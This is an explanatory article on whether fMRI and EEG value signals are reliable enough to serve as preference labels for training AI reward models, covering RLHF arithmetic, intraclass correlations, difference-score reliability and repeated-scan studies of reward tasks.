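# Reliability of fMRI and EEG value signals as reward labels for training AI

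## Reward models, preference labels and the brain's value signals

A reward model is a program that scores the outputs of an AI system. Developers train it on people's judgements, most often records of which of two answers a person preferred, and then use its scores to train the system. But people contradict one another, and they contradict themselves when asked again later. Several research groups have proposed recording a person's brain activity during the judgement and computing a label from it, to use alongside or instead of the stated preference. The recordings come mostly from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in the brain, and electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages at the scalp. Both techniques detect responses that rise and fall with how much a person values something. To serve as training labels, those responses would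 also have to be reliable.

### From preferences to a reward

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels, each recording which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred, and fit a reward model to these labels. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

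The second step rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength p, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

which is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that A wins 73% of the time, two points 88%, three points 95%. Only differences count: add ten to every score and no prediction changes.

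In practice the reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into one number. For each labelled pair, developers compute both scores and adjust the model to reduce the loss

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected)

averaged over all pairs. The arithmetic explains why bad labels matter. Suppose the model already scores A three points above B. A label in favour of A adds a loss of 0.05 and barely moves anything. A label in favour of B adds a loss of 3.05 and pushes on the score difference about twenty times as hard, so one wrong label on an easy pair undoes a good many right ones. Purely random mistakes at least do predictable damage. If people prefer A 88% of the time and some fault flips a fifth of the labels at random, A wins about 73% of the recorded comparisons, and the fitted lead shrinks from two points to one. The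 order survives. A mistake that recurs, such as a weakness for long answers, enters the scores exactly as a real preference would.

For the third step, the language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) writes answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

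where x is a prompt and y an answer. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting point π₀, and β sets the price of moving. Developers include that term because a reward model is only a proxy. Past some point, further training raises the measured reward while true quality falls, which is what researchers mean by over-optimisation. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT took over, used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 in the reinforcement stage, according to Lambert. No person labels the answers that the policy writes in that last stage. The reward model has to extrapolate to them from the labels it has, whatever those labels came from.

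### What people still label in 2026

Human preference is now one of several sources of reward. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer automatically against a known solution or a set of tests, and they train on the result. Where no such check exists, they may use rubrics. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a rubric breaks quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges the answer on each one, and the judgements are combined into a single score that depends strongly on the judge. Language models also supply preference labels. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that of a label from a leading AI model at less than a cent.

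Developers still pay people for preference labels. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) write in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that reliance on human feedback is growing because many realistic language tasks are hard to check reliably by automatic means. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the jobs that workers on data platforms do to improve the company's models. As a rule of thumb, Lambert writes, human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. In some of the research Lambert reviews, the best results came from sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

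A brain-derived label (one computed from a recording instead of taken from a stated judgement) therefore has to compete with existing labels that cost one dollar and one cent. It is unlikely to be cheaper, so it would have to be more accurate than a button press or carry information that a button press lacks.

### What fMRI and EEG record

fMRI measures the activity of nerve cells at one remove. Active tissue draws in oxygenated blood, and the scanner detects the change in oxygenation, the blood-oxygen-level-dependent or BOLD signal. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a theoretical paper that proposes training large AI models on brain data, compares the available techniques. fMRI has high spatial resolution and reaches the whole brain, deep structures included. It is also slow and expensive, and the subject has to lie still in the machine. The slowness comes from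 the blood. After a brief event the BOLD signal takes about five seconds to peak and another ten or so to settle, so the responses to events a few seconds apart pile up on one another, and analysts have to pull them apart with a statistical model.

EEG measures electrical activity directly, on a scale of milliseconds. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues sampled 64 scalp electrodes a thousand times a second while people judged AI-generated images. The equipment is cheap, and some of it is wearable. But the skull blurs the voltages, which makes it hard to tell where in the brain a signal arose, and the electrodes mostly pick up activity in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. A few groups, including the one behind *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), instead use functional near-infrared spectroscopy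 (fNIRS), which detects changes in blood oxygen with light. The equipment is portable, but it measures only the surface of the cortex.

With any of these techniques, a single trial is a poor measurement. The BOLD response to an event is seldom more than about 1% of the signal, and breathing, heartbeat, small head movements and scanner drift produce changes of similar size. The EEG response to an event is a few microvolts, while ongoing brain activity is several times larger, and blinks and jaw clenching add further noise. Researchers average over many trials to reduce the noise, which falls with the square root of the number of trials if it is independent from trial to trial. If the response is 5 microvolts and the noise is 20, averaging 16 trials reduces the noise to 5 microvolts, and averaging 100 reduces it to 2. This is impractical for reward labels because each label belongs to one answer,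 and recordings of a person seeing the same answer 100 times would mostly reflect boredom.

Researchers could instead pool many people's brain responses to the same answer. Donoso describes neuroimaging data as noisy and distinctively individual, so researchers must align the signals across subjects before combining them. Pooling also loses information about individual tastes.

### The signals in question

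In decision science, "subjective value" is how much an option is worth to a particular person, as inferred from that person's choices, ratings or bids. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, describe it as a common currency, a single scale for comparing things as unlike as a meal and a sum of money. A value signal is a measured brain response that rises or falls with subjective value. In fMRI, the two most important regions are the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), on the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes. Bartra and colleagues found that responses in both regions rise with value when people face a decision and when they receive an outcome, for money as well as for basic rewards such as juice. This breadth makes the signals attractive as reward labels, because a signal limited to one basic reward would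 be of little use in judging essays.

Both regions also respond to things other than value, however. Donoso's review links the ventral striatum to novelty-seeking, effort and the confirmation of a new rule, and the vmPFC to confidence. An answer could therefore change the signal because it is unusual, or because the reader feels sure of their verdict, whether favorable or unfavorable. Bartra and colleagues add that some brain areas respond to salience, reacting strongly to both very good and very bad outcomes. An experiment that offers only rewards cannot distinguish these areas from ones that track value.

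The best-known EEG counterpart is the reward positivity, a deflection about 250 to 350 milliseconds after feedback. Researchers usually measure it as the average response to wins minus the average response to losses. Defined this way, it is calculated across a set of trials, so a single answer doesn't have one. To label one answer, a developer needs a decoder, a statistical model that predicts a choice, rating or error from a recording.

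Error-related potentials are EEG responses that appear when a person notices an error, their own or a machine's. Robotics researchers have mostly used them only to detect whether an error occurred. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) argues that this yes-or-no use wastes information, because the signal is graded and probabilistic. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) notes that the potential comes only after the error has happened. This delay is a serious drawback for steering a car in real time, but much less of one for labelling a finished answer. A bigger problem for labelling is that a signal that detects errors does not rank two answers that are both free of them.

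Decoders are also generally trained on what people said or which buttons they pressed. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on participants' own judgements of "satisfied" or "unsatisfied", and dropped the trials on which a person judged the same image both ways. A consistent bias in the stated judgements will therefore pass into the brain-derived labels too.

### How experiments elicit a value signal

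Much of the evidence on these signals comes from simple games with money or snacks. In the monetary incentive delay task, a standard task in fMRI research on reward, each trial starts with a shape that indicates how much money is at stake, say five dollars. After a couple of seconds, a target appears briefly, and the participant must press a button before it disappears. The participant then sees the result. Researchers usually adjust the target's duration so that people succeed on about two trials in three. Because the cue and the result come at different times, researchers can study anticipation separately from outcome. For anticipation, they compare brain responses to a five-dollar cue and a cue that offers nothing. For outcome, they compare responses to hits and misses.

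EEG researchers tend to prefer gambling games. In a common version, the participant picks one of two doors on a screen, and an arrow shows a gain of perhaps fifty cents or a loss of twenty-five. The loss is smaller because people feel losses more keenly. The computer fixes the sequence in advance, half gains and half losses, so participants cannot improve with practice. The reward positivity is the difference between the average EEG responses to gains and to losses.

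Bidding tasks measure personal taste more directly. The participant receives some money, sees a series of items such as snacks and states the most they would pay for each. At the end, the experimenter picks one trial to carry out and draws a price at random. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant buys the item at that price; otherwise they keep the money. Because the bid doesn't affect the price, the best strategy is to bid honestly. Overbidding could mean paying more than the item is worth to them, and underbidding could mean missing a bargain. Analysts then look for brain responses that rise with the bids.

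The difference between these designs matters a good deal for labelling. In the incentive delay and gambling tasks, the experimenter sets the values. Everybody prefers five dollars to nothing, and the brain response confirms that a person has registered this. Bids vary from person to person and from snack to snack, much as preferences between answers do. Bartra and colleagues made the same distinction when they selected studies for review. They assumed that people prefer more money to less, but for music or flavours they required choices or ratings to establish who preferred what.

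Even bidding for a snack is quite different from comparing two drafts of an email. When an arrow appears on a screen, analysts can align the recording to that exact moment. But a reader forms an opinion of a draft gradually, over many seconds, and may revise it at the last line. Donoso suggests tracking readers' eyes to match brain signals to successive passages of a text. Zhang and colleagues timed their analysis from the response, using a two-second window that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press.

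### Why record the brain at all

Part of the appeal of a brain signal is that it might spare people the tiring work of labelling. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* makes this case for error-related potentials, which arise involuntarily, so a robot can collect an evaluation without interrupting anybody. The argument is stronger for someone who is watching a robot anyway than for a paid annotator, who still has to read both answers and is spared only the button press. Someone also has to fit the electrodes, and the same paper notes that many earlier systems needed fresh calibration for every user or continual adjustment of the decoder.

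A more ambitious argument is that brain data could capture evaluations that people do not report. Donoso reasons that all voluntary action originates in the brain, so brain activity must contain everything that behaviour reveals and more, including hesitation, confidence and rejected alternatives. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) likewise suggests that brain measurements could offer richer information about a decision than the decision itself, and compares their use to process supervision, in which developers train a model on the steps of a solution as well as on the final answer. The premise is hard to dispute, but it does not show that a recording captures this information, and Donoso's notation distinguishes brain activity from the recording. Donoso also borrows a sensible test from earlier work, that brain data are worth having when they cost less than behavioural data or when behaviour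 cannot supply the information. fMRI is far from meeting the first condition. Under the second, if a person cannot express an evaluation, the developer has no report against which to check the decoder.

The argument from disability is stronger. Zhang and colleagues have in mind people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that progressively paralyses the body but often leaves thought and preference intact, although the ten participants in their experiment were healthy. Someone who can neither speak nor type may have no other way to express a preference, so even a mediocre decoder could be well worth having. Mistakes also do little harm in this application. The decoder decides only whether the system should try again on the current image and doesn't change the model's parameters, so a mistake leads to one unnecessary revision or one missed one.

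A training label has to meet a stricter standard, because its errors carry into the reward model, and the optimiser then pushes the policy towards whatever that model overrates. Researchers therefore need to establish whether the same person, shown the same answer on another day, would produce the same brain-derived label, and whether that label tracks the person's preferences closely enough to improve on simply asking them.

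## Which kind of reliability a reward label needs

A reliability figure always refers to a particular ranking. Most published figures for brain signals describe how consistently a signal ranks people, whereas a reward label has to rank outputs for one person. A signal can do either of these well and the other badly, so it would usually be a mistake for a developer to treat the published figure for the ventral striatum, for example, as the quality of a label.

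### What an intraclass correlation measures

The usual coefficient is the intraclass correlation (ICC). In its most general form, as Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) write it in *Intraclass correlation*, it is a ratio:

ICC = variance of interest / (variance of interest + unwanted variance)

At 0.5 the two variances are equal. Which one counts as error depends on what the analyst wants to measure. In *A taxonomy of reliability indices for cluster‐level constructs*, Jorgensen and Jak (2026) use the example of schools, each rated by several of its own teachers. The aim is to tell schools apart, so disagreement between teachers at the same school counts as error. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports that the aim with brain and body recordings is usually to tell people apart.

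Rocha and colleagues explain generalizability theory, which splits variance by its source. If several people respond to the same outputs in each of several sessions, each response is the overall average plus seven kinds of departure from it, each with its own variance.

| Source of variance | Example | Ranking people | Ranking one person's outputs within a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (P) | One reader responds strongly to everything | Signal | Cancels |
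| Item (I) | Everyone responds more to draft A | Cancels | Signal |
| Session (S) | The scanner reads high for everyone on Tuesday | Cancels | Cancels |
| Person × item (PI) | One reader has a taste for draft A | Error | Signal |
| Person × session (PS) | One reader is in a good mood on Tuesday | Error | Cancels |
| Item × session (IS) | Overnight news makes draft A stale for everyone | Cancels | Error |
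| Remainder (E) | Chance, and anything peculiar to one person, item and session | Error | Error |

Writing V for each variance, the two reliabilities of a single response are

between-person ICC = V(P) / (V(P) + V(PI) + V(PS) + V(E))

item reliability = (V(I) + V(PI)) / (V(I) + V(PI) + V(IS) + V(E))

Individual taste, V(PI), is a nuisance to somebody ranking people and the very thing wanted by somebody who asks what one person prefers. (A developer who wants a single reward for all users is in a third position, since only V(I) is then signal and differences in taste become error again.)

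If V(P) is 4, V(E) is 3, V(IS) is 0 and the other variances in the two formulas are 1, the between-person ICC is 4/9, or 0.44, and the item reliability is 2/5, or 0.40. Laboratories seldom report the reliability of single responses. They average each person's responses over a session, and with 40 items per session this divides V(PI) and V(E) by 40 and raises the ICC to 4/5.1, or 0.78. Item reliability is still 0.40, because an average over outputs can't distinguish one output from another.

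Versions of the ICC also differ in strictness. Liljequist and colleagues explain that a consistency ICC ignores a shift that raises every score in a session equally, while an absolute-agreement ICC counts it as error. Even a consistency ICC can be below 1 when the order of scores is unchanged. Peer Community In's *Response to Reviewers*, from the peer review of a study of fMRI reward tasks, gives an example where every score in the second session is three times the score in the first. The correlation is 1.0, but the consistency ICC is 0.60. Tripling every response would not change a label that records only which of two outputs scored higher.

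### Two extreme cases

The two kinds of reliability can differ widely, as in this invented example. Six people each read drafts A, B and C in two sessions, and the numbers are the sizes of their brain responses.

| Reader | Session 1 (A, B, C) | Session 2 (A, B, C) | Session averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0, 4.0, 6.0 | 2.1, 4.1, 6.1 | 4.0, then 4.1 |
| Ben | 6.1, 2.1, 4.1 | 6.2, 2.2, 4.2 | 4.1, then 4.2 |
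| Cara | 4.2, 6.2, 2.2 | 4.1, 6.1, 2.1 | 4.2, then 4.1 |
| Dan | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 1 | 2, then 2 |
| Eve | 13, 11, 12 | 13, 13, 10 | 12, then 12 |
| Fay | 22, 23, 21 | 20, 23, 23 | 22, then 22 |

Ana, Ben and Cara have different tastes, and each orders the drafts identically in both sessions, so their item reliability is perfect. But their averages are nearly equal, and the small differences between them do not persist, so the consistency ICC for the three people's session averages is exactly 0. A paper reporting that ICC would make the signal look worthless, even though every preference label computed from the signal would be the same in both sessions.

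Dan, Eve and Fay show the opposite pattern. Fay always responds far more strongly than Eve, and Eve than Dan, which gives an ICC of 1. But for each reader, the correlation between responses to the drafts in the two sessions is 0. Of the three comparisons each reader makes, one comes out the same way in session 2, one is reversed and one ends in a tie. This signal might work very well as a marker of some personal trait, but as a source of labels it is no better than chance.

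### Shifts between sessions

A person in a good mood may respond more strongly to everything. Suppose draft A normally evokes a response of 5 and draft B a response of 4, and a good mood on Tuesday adds 2 to any response that day. If the person reads both drafts on Tuesday, the responses are 7 and 6, and A still scores higher. But if they read A on Monday and B on Tuesday, the responses are 5 and 6, and B is labeled the better draft.

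With the variances used earlier, the item reliability of 0.40 holds for comparisons within a session. Comparisons across sessions also include V(PS), which lowers reliability to 2/6, or 0.33. A developer can avoid this loss by recording both members of a pair in the same session, or by subtracting each session's average from its scores if every session contains a similar mix of outputs. The correction matters more when training a reward model on raw brain scores instead of pairs, because the model would otherwise be fitted to differences between sessions as if the outputs had caused them.

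A shift in the signal cancels out of a comparison only if it is the same for all outputs. Hunger may raise the response to a recipe but not to a cover letter, and that difference is part of the remainder, V(E), which is error in any comparison. If fatigue makes responses decline steadily over an hour, whichever answer comes first has an advantage. Randomising the order turns that bias into noise but does not remove the error.

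### Averaging repeats

Repeated measurement makes an average more reliable, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the gain. If one measurement has reliability r, the average of k of them has reliability

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Starting from 0.4, two repeats give 0.57, six give 0.80 and fourteen give 0.90. Starting from 0.1, it takes 36 repeats to reach 0.80.

EEG researchers routinely use the formula with k = 2. *Advancing the reporting of pediatric EEG data* (Xu, Monachino and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which software splits each participant's trials at random into two halves, averages each half and correlates the two averages across participants. Because each half contains only half the trials, the formula then estimates the reliability of the full set. The software repeats this a thousand times or more with new random splits. The correlation runs across participants, so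 the result is again a between-person figure. To estimate item reliability, a laboratory would have to show one person each output at least twice and correlate the two sets of responses across outputs.

Running the formula backwards shows that many respectable reliability coefficients come from averaging trials that are individually unreliable. Rocha and colleagues discuss an experiment that recorded the brain's response to mistakes in three tasks of 420 trials each. In one task, the response ranked people with a reliability of 0.86, compared with 0.76 and 0.77 in the others, although single trials were about equally informative in all three. People made more mistakes in that task, on about 21% of trials, which gave the researchers more responses to average. A reliability of 0.86 for an average of about 88 mistakes implies a reliability of roughly 0.07 for a single mistake.

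The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that errors are independent across repeats. Repeats on the same day share that day's mood, so averaging more of them does not remove its effect. In the earlier example, a single response ranked people with an ICC of 0.44. The formula predicts 0.97 for an average of 40 responses, but the actual figure was 0.78 because averaging did not reduce V(PS). V(IS) limits reliability in the same way when outputs are ranked within a session.

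### A pairwise label is a difference score

Like the Bradley–Terry model, a pairwise label depends only on the difference between two scores. To compute one from brain recordings, a developer subtracts the score for output B from the score for output A and keeps the sign. Psychologists have long distrusted subtraction, for a reason that is easy to derive. Take two scores with variance 1, reliability r and correlation c. Their difference has variance 2 − 2c. If the noise in the two scores is independent, the difference contains the noise of both, 2(1 − r), and what remains is 2(r − c). Hence

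reliability of the difference = (r − c) / (1 − c)

*Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* (2026) gives a more general version for scores of unequal reliability. Subtraction removes whatever the two scores share, most of which is stable, but not the noise. In *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* (2014), average reaction times in each condition of a task had reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93. Scores that removed one condition's reaction time from another's, by subtraction or by regression, had reliabilities of 0.02 to 0.25. If two scores each have a reliability of 0.92 and correlate at 0.90, their difference has a reliability of 0.20.

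In labelling, c is the correlation between a person's responses to the two members of a pair, taken over many pairs. If the pairs are random draws from one pool of outputs, c is zero and the difference is as reliable as the scores. But developers compare answers to the same prompt, and a reader who loves cooking may respond strongly to any answer about bread, good or bad, which would raise c. If item reliability is 0.4 over a varied pool and responses to answers to the same prompt correlate at 0.2, the difference has a reliability of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. At a correlation of 0.3, it would be 0.14. It is safest to measure the reliability of the differences directly, using the kind of pairs that people will label.

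Difference scores can still be reliable when the true differences are large compared with the noise. Subtraction also removes noise that both measurements share, such as the person's mood, which is why within-session pairs are more reliable. But many brain measures, including the reward positivity and many fMRI measures, are already one response minus another before anyone forms a pair. A value signal also tracks a graded quantity, and *Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* (2025) reports that fMRI measures of that kind, like differences between conditions, were less reliable than responses to the mere onset of a stimulus.

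### The reliability paradox

Experimental psychologists call an effect reliable when studies repeatedly find it. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested whether such effects also rank people consistently. They gave seven well-known tasks to three groups of students, 154 in all before exclusions, and retested them about three weeks later. In the flanker task, people press a key to show which way an arrow points, and they are slower when neighbouring arrows point the other way. In the first group, reaction times had an ICC of 0.74 when the neighbours pointed the same way and 0.66 when they pointed the other way. Psychologists care about the difference between these two times, which had an ICC of 0.40. In another task, people responded faster to a large letter than to the small letters composing it. That effect was highly robust and had a similar average size in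 both sessions, but its ICC was 0.

Such results depend on how much people differ as well as on measurement error. The flanker slowing had a standard error of measurement of only 15 milliseconds, but the students were so alike that even this small error disturbed their ranking. Variation between people is the numerator of the ICC, but it counts as noise in a test of whether an average effect differs from zero. Experimenters have spent decades choosing tasks on which everybody behaves much the same way, and those tasks are the least useful for measuring differences between people.

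Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, argues that there is no paradox. The ICC depends on the ratio of individual differences to measurement error, whereas the power to detect an average effect depends on their sum, and the ratio of two numbers doesn't determine their sum. The mathematics seems right, but Hedge and colleagues' point about how experimenters select tasks still holds. The problem can be fixed. Kucina, Wells and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, redesigned some of the same tasks and obtained reliable individual differences in fewer than 100 trials per task.

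Brain recordings show the same pattern. *Robust group- but limited individual-level (longitudinal) reliability* (2022), a study of learned fear, found ICCs of 0.17 and 0.01 for fMRI responses in two phases of an experiment whose group results were robust. Low figures like these do not rule out a good label, since Ana, Ben and Cara would also produce an ICC of 0. De Schryver, Hughes and colleagues (2016) argue in *Unreliable Yet Still Replicable* that low reliability is a problem only for someone who wants to distinguish individuals within a group. A labeller isn't trying to do that.

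A robust group effect doesn't guarantee good labels either. For example, wins might evoke a larger response than losses by half the standard deviation of the noise on a single trial. With 50 trials of each kind, the average response to wins would be larger than the average response to losses in more than 99% of people, and an experimenter could reasonably call the effect solid. But a label is much closer to a comparison of one win with one loss, where the larger response identifies the win only 64% of the time.

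### From correlation to agreement

Brain studies mostly report correlations, while a natural measure for preference labels is how often two of them agree. For two normally distributed scores with averages of zero and a correlation of r, the signs agree with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

The formula follows from geometry. Any such pair of scores can be built from two independent standard normal variables. These variables define a point on a plane, and the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Each score is positive on one side of a straight line through the origin and negative on the other. If the scores have correlation r, the two lines cross at an angle of arccos(r), and the signs disagree only when the point falls in one of two opposite wedges between the lines. The wedges take up arccos(r)/π of the circle, so the signs agree with probability 1 − arccos(r)/π.

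Statisticians know the same relation through Kendall's tau, which *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) defines as the probability that two measures order a random pair of cases the same way, minus the probability that they order it the opposite way. For normal data, tau equals (2/π)·arcsin(r), a result that *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) traces to Greiner in 1909. Adding 1 to tau and dividing the sum by 2 gives the agreement formula. So if r is the item reliability, the formula gives the chance that a second recording would order two randomly chosen outputs the same way as the first.

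With an item reliability of 0.4, arcsin(0.4) is 0.41 radians and agreement with a repeat measurement is about 63%. Agreement with the true ordering is higher because a repeat measurement adds its own noise. Jorgensen and Jak note that reliability is the squared correlation between observed and true scores, so the correlation to use in the formula is the square root of 0.4, or 0.63, which gives about 72%.

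| Item reliability | Agreement with a repeat | Agreement with the true ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 65% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 72% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 90% |

The conversion also works in reverse. Someone who makes the same choice on 75% of repeated comparisons has an item reliability of about 0.71, and their choices match their settled preferences about 82% of the time.

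These figures assume that the scores are roughly normal, that errors are independent between occasions, and that the difference between the two scores averages zero. The last assumption is needed because a person who always picks the answer on the left will agree with themselves perfectly without providing any information about the answers. The "true" ordering is the one that endless repeats would converge on, so it includes any stable bias, such as a preference for long answers.

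The pairs also have to resemble those on which r was measured, and in training they may not. If the item variance is 2 and the error variance is 3, reliability is 0.4. If a policy's answers later become more alike, so that their true scores spread half as widely, the item variance falls to 0.5 and reliability to 0.14. Agreement with the true ordering then falls from 72% to 62%, even though the recordings are no noisier. Showing people only the difficult comparisons would have a similar effect.

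Most importantly, a between-person ICC cannot replace item reliability in this formula. The 63% agreement implied by an ICC of 0.4 for single scores is about which of two people responds more strongly. For Ana, Ben and Cara, the ICC of 0 would predict labels that repeat half the time, but their labels always repeat. For Dan, Eve and Fay, an ICC of 1 would wrongly predict perfect labels.

Reliability also limits how well a brain-derived label can agree with a stated one. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, a rule that goes back to Charles Spearman and that Hedge and colleagues and Krajcsi both give. Suppose that a value signal would correlate at 0.7 with a person's settled preferences without noise, and that its item reliability is 0.4. A single recording then correlates at 0.44 with those preferences and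 orders 65% of pairs correctly. A button press with an item reliability of 0.7 and no systematic bias orders 82% of pairs correctly. The two labels would agree with each other only 62% of the time. Even with a perfect true correlation, the signal would agree with the button just 68% of the time, so low agreement could mean that the recording is noisy or that it measures something other than preference. Telling these apart requires recording the same person's response to the same outputs more than once.

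## Repeated fMRI scans of the reward response

Many laboratories have scanned the same people more than once while they played for money, nearly always to test whether the scans rank people consistently. Responses in the ventral striatum usually have a low intraclass correlation (ICC), which means they rank people inconsistently. The reason for the low ICC matters more to an AI developer than the score itself. If the scans are noisy, labels computed from them will be noisy too. If people's responses really change from day to day, the harm to the labels depends on what changes. If the ICC is low only because people respond alike, the labels may still be good.

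### Averages across many tasks

In *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020) combined 90 experiments with 1,008 participants and found a mean ICC of 0.397. They also analysed new repeat scans of 45 people in the US Human Connectome Project and 20 in New Zealand's Dunedin Study, covering 11 common tasks. In the regions they had chosen in advance for each task, ICCs ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. They concluded that these measures are not yet suitable for finding markers of disease or studying differences between individuals.

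*Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response* (Mattoni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists six ICCs for reward tasks from the meta-analysis, averaging 0.38: 0.14, 0.28, 0.29, 0.39, 0.58 and 0.59. Some of the spread is probably due to chance, because the experiments were small. The median sample in the meta-analysis was 18 people, according to *Impact of analytic decisions on test–retest reliability of individual and group estimates* (Demidenko, Mumford and Poldrack, 2024). With 18 people, an ICC of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.7.

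### One task analysed 240 ways

Demidenko and colleagues tested whether different analysis methods would make the measurements more reliable. They used scans from three groups of young people, 260 in all, who had performed the monetary incentive delay task twice on each of two visits. The visits were on average one to three years apart, depending on the group. The researchers analysed the scans in 240 ways, using every combination of five degrees of spatial smoothing, four treatments of head movement, three definitions of the anticipation period and four comparisons between conditions. For each combination, they calculated an ICC at every point in the regions that the task activates, and took the median. Between visits, the typical median was 0.15 in the youngest group and 0.21 in the other two. The best combinations reached only 0.34 to 0.53.

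The median ICC depended most on what the analyst subtracted from the response to a large possible win. Subtracting the response to a neutral cue, which offers no money, isolates the effect of the money. The median ICC was 0.17 higher when the analyst instead subtracted an "implicit baseline", meaning whatever parts of the task were left out of the statistical model. Heavier smoothing raised it by up to 0.07, and stricter correction for head movement lowered it by about 0.05.

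The gain in reliability from the implicit baseline is hard to interpret. The response to a cue, minus baseline, includes the response to seeing a shape on a screen. The baseline also changes with the model. When the researchers modelled only the cue, the baseline contained the wait and the button press, and when they modelled only the wait, it contained the cue. The two brain maps were nearly opposite. The highest ICCs were in visual and motor areas, so an analyst who picks the most reliable version may end up with a reliable measure of looking at shapes and pressing a button.

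Demidenko and colleagues describe reliability as poor in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the ventral striatum that reward researchers study most, and Mattoni and colleagues give their ICC as below 0.10. Yet maps of the group's average response were very stable, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.87 between visits, so the task activated much the same places in a similar order of strength. In *Test-retest reliability of task-based and resting-state blood oxygen level dependence*, Holiga, Sambataro and colleagues (2018) also found excellent reliability for group maps but poor to good reliability for individuals.

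### Four people and 44 evenings

Mattoni and colleagues instead scanned a few people many times. Their dataset, the Night Owls Scan Club, contains 44 usable sessions from four adults aged 22 to 26, who came to the laboratory in the evening about twice a week. In each session they played two rounds of the incentive delay task, for three dollars or nothing, and two rounds of a card-guessing game with wins and losses. Between the first and second rounds, they recalled a happy memory while listening to music in the scanner, which raised their mood by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. They also rated their mood and alertness.

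Scans taken only days apart agreed no better than scans taken years apart. In the incentive delay task, the retest ICC was between 0.07 and 0.15, depending on the analysis. In the card game, the ventral striatum's ICC was between about zero and 0.15, and several of the statistical models failed to converge.

To find out whether noise was responsible, the researchers estimated the response to each trial separately. They then split the trials of each round at random into two halves and correlated the halves across rounds. For the ventral striatum, this split-half reliability averaged 0.61 for anticipation in the incentive delay task and 0.48 for outcomes in the card game. It rose with the number of trials and levelled off at about 25 reward trials. (The Spearman–Brown formula predicts no such plateau: a reliability of 0.6 with 25 trials should become 0.75 with 50. Either the noise is not independent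 from trial to trial, or 44 sessions are too few to trace the curve.)

The researchers inferred that a single round measures that evening's response reasonably well, and that the response changes from one evening to the next. As evidence, they reported that mood and alertness together explained on average 10% of each person's variation in anticipatory response in the striatum. The highest figure, 31%, was for one participant on a whole-brain measure.

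### Change or noise

The inference depends on comparing reliability figures for two different quantities. The split-half figure is for responses to reward trials alone, while the retest ICC is for the difference between reward and neutral trials, or between wins and losses. Anything that raises all responses in a round will make the halves agree, but subtracting one condition from the other removes it and can leave mostly noise.

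*Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* reports both kinds of reliability for both kinds of measure. Participants clicked to collect or reject pictures of shells, shown against background images they had learned to associate with winning or losing money. The background favoured the correct action on some trials and the wrong one on others. The researchers scanned 69 people, some of them recovering from alcohol dependence, twice about three weeks apart. The table gives the ICCs for the ventral striatum.

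| Measure | Two halves of the first session | First and second sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Background favours the correct action | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Background favours the wrong action | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Difference between the two | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| Graded response to money value and button presses | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The responses to single conditions were much like the Night Owls result, agreeing well within a session but poorly between sessions. The difference between conditions was unreliable even within a session, and so was the graded response, which is the closest of the four to a value signal. The paper suggests that the graded response reflects a changeable state, but a state that lasted through the session would have made the two halves agree, and they did not. Participants' button presses did follow the value of the background consistently, with a split-half reliability of 0.97.

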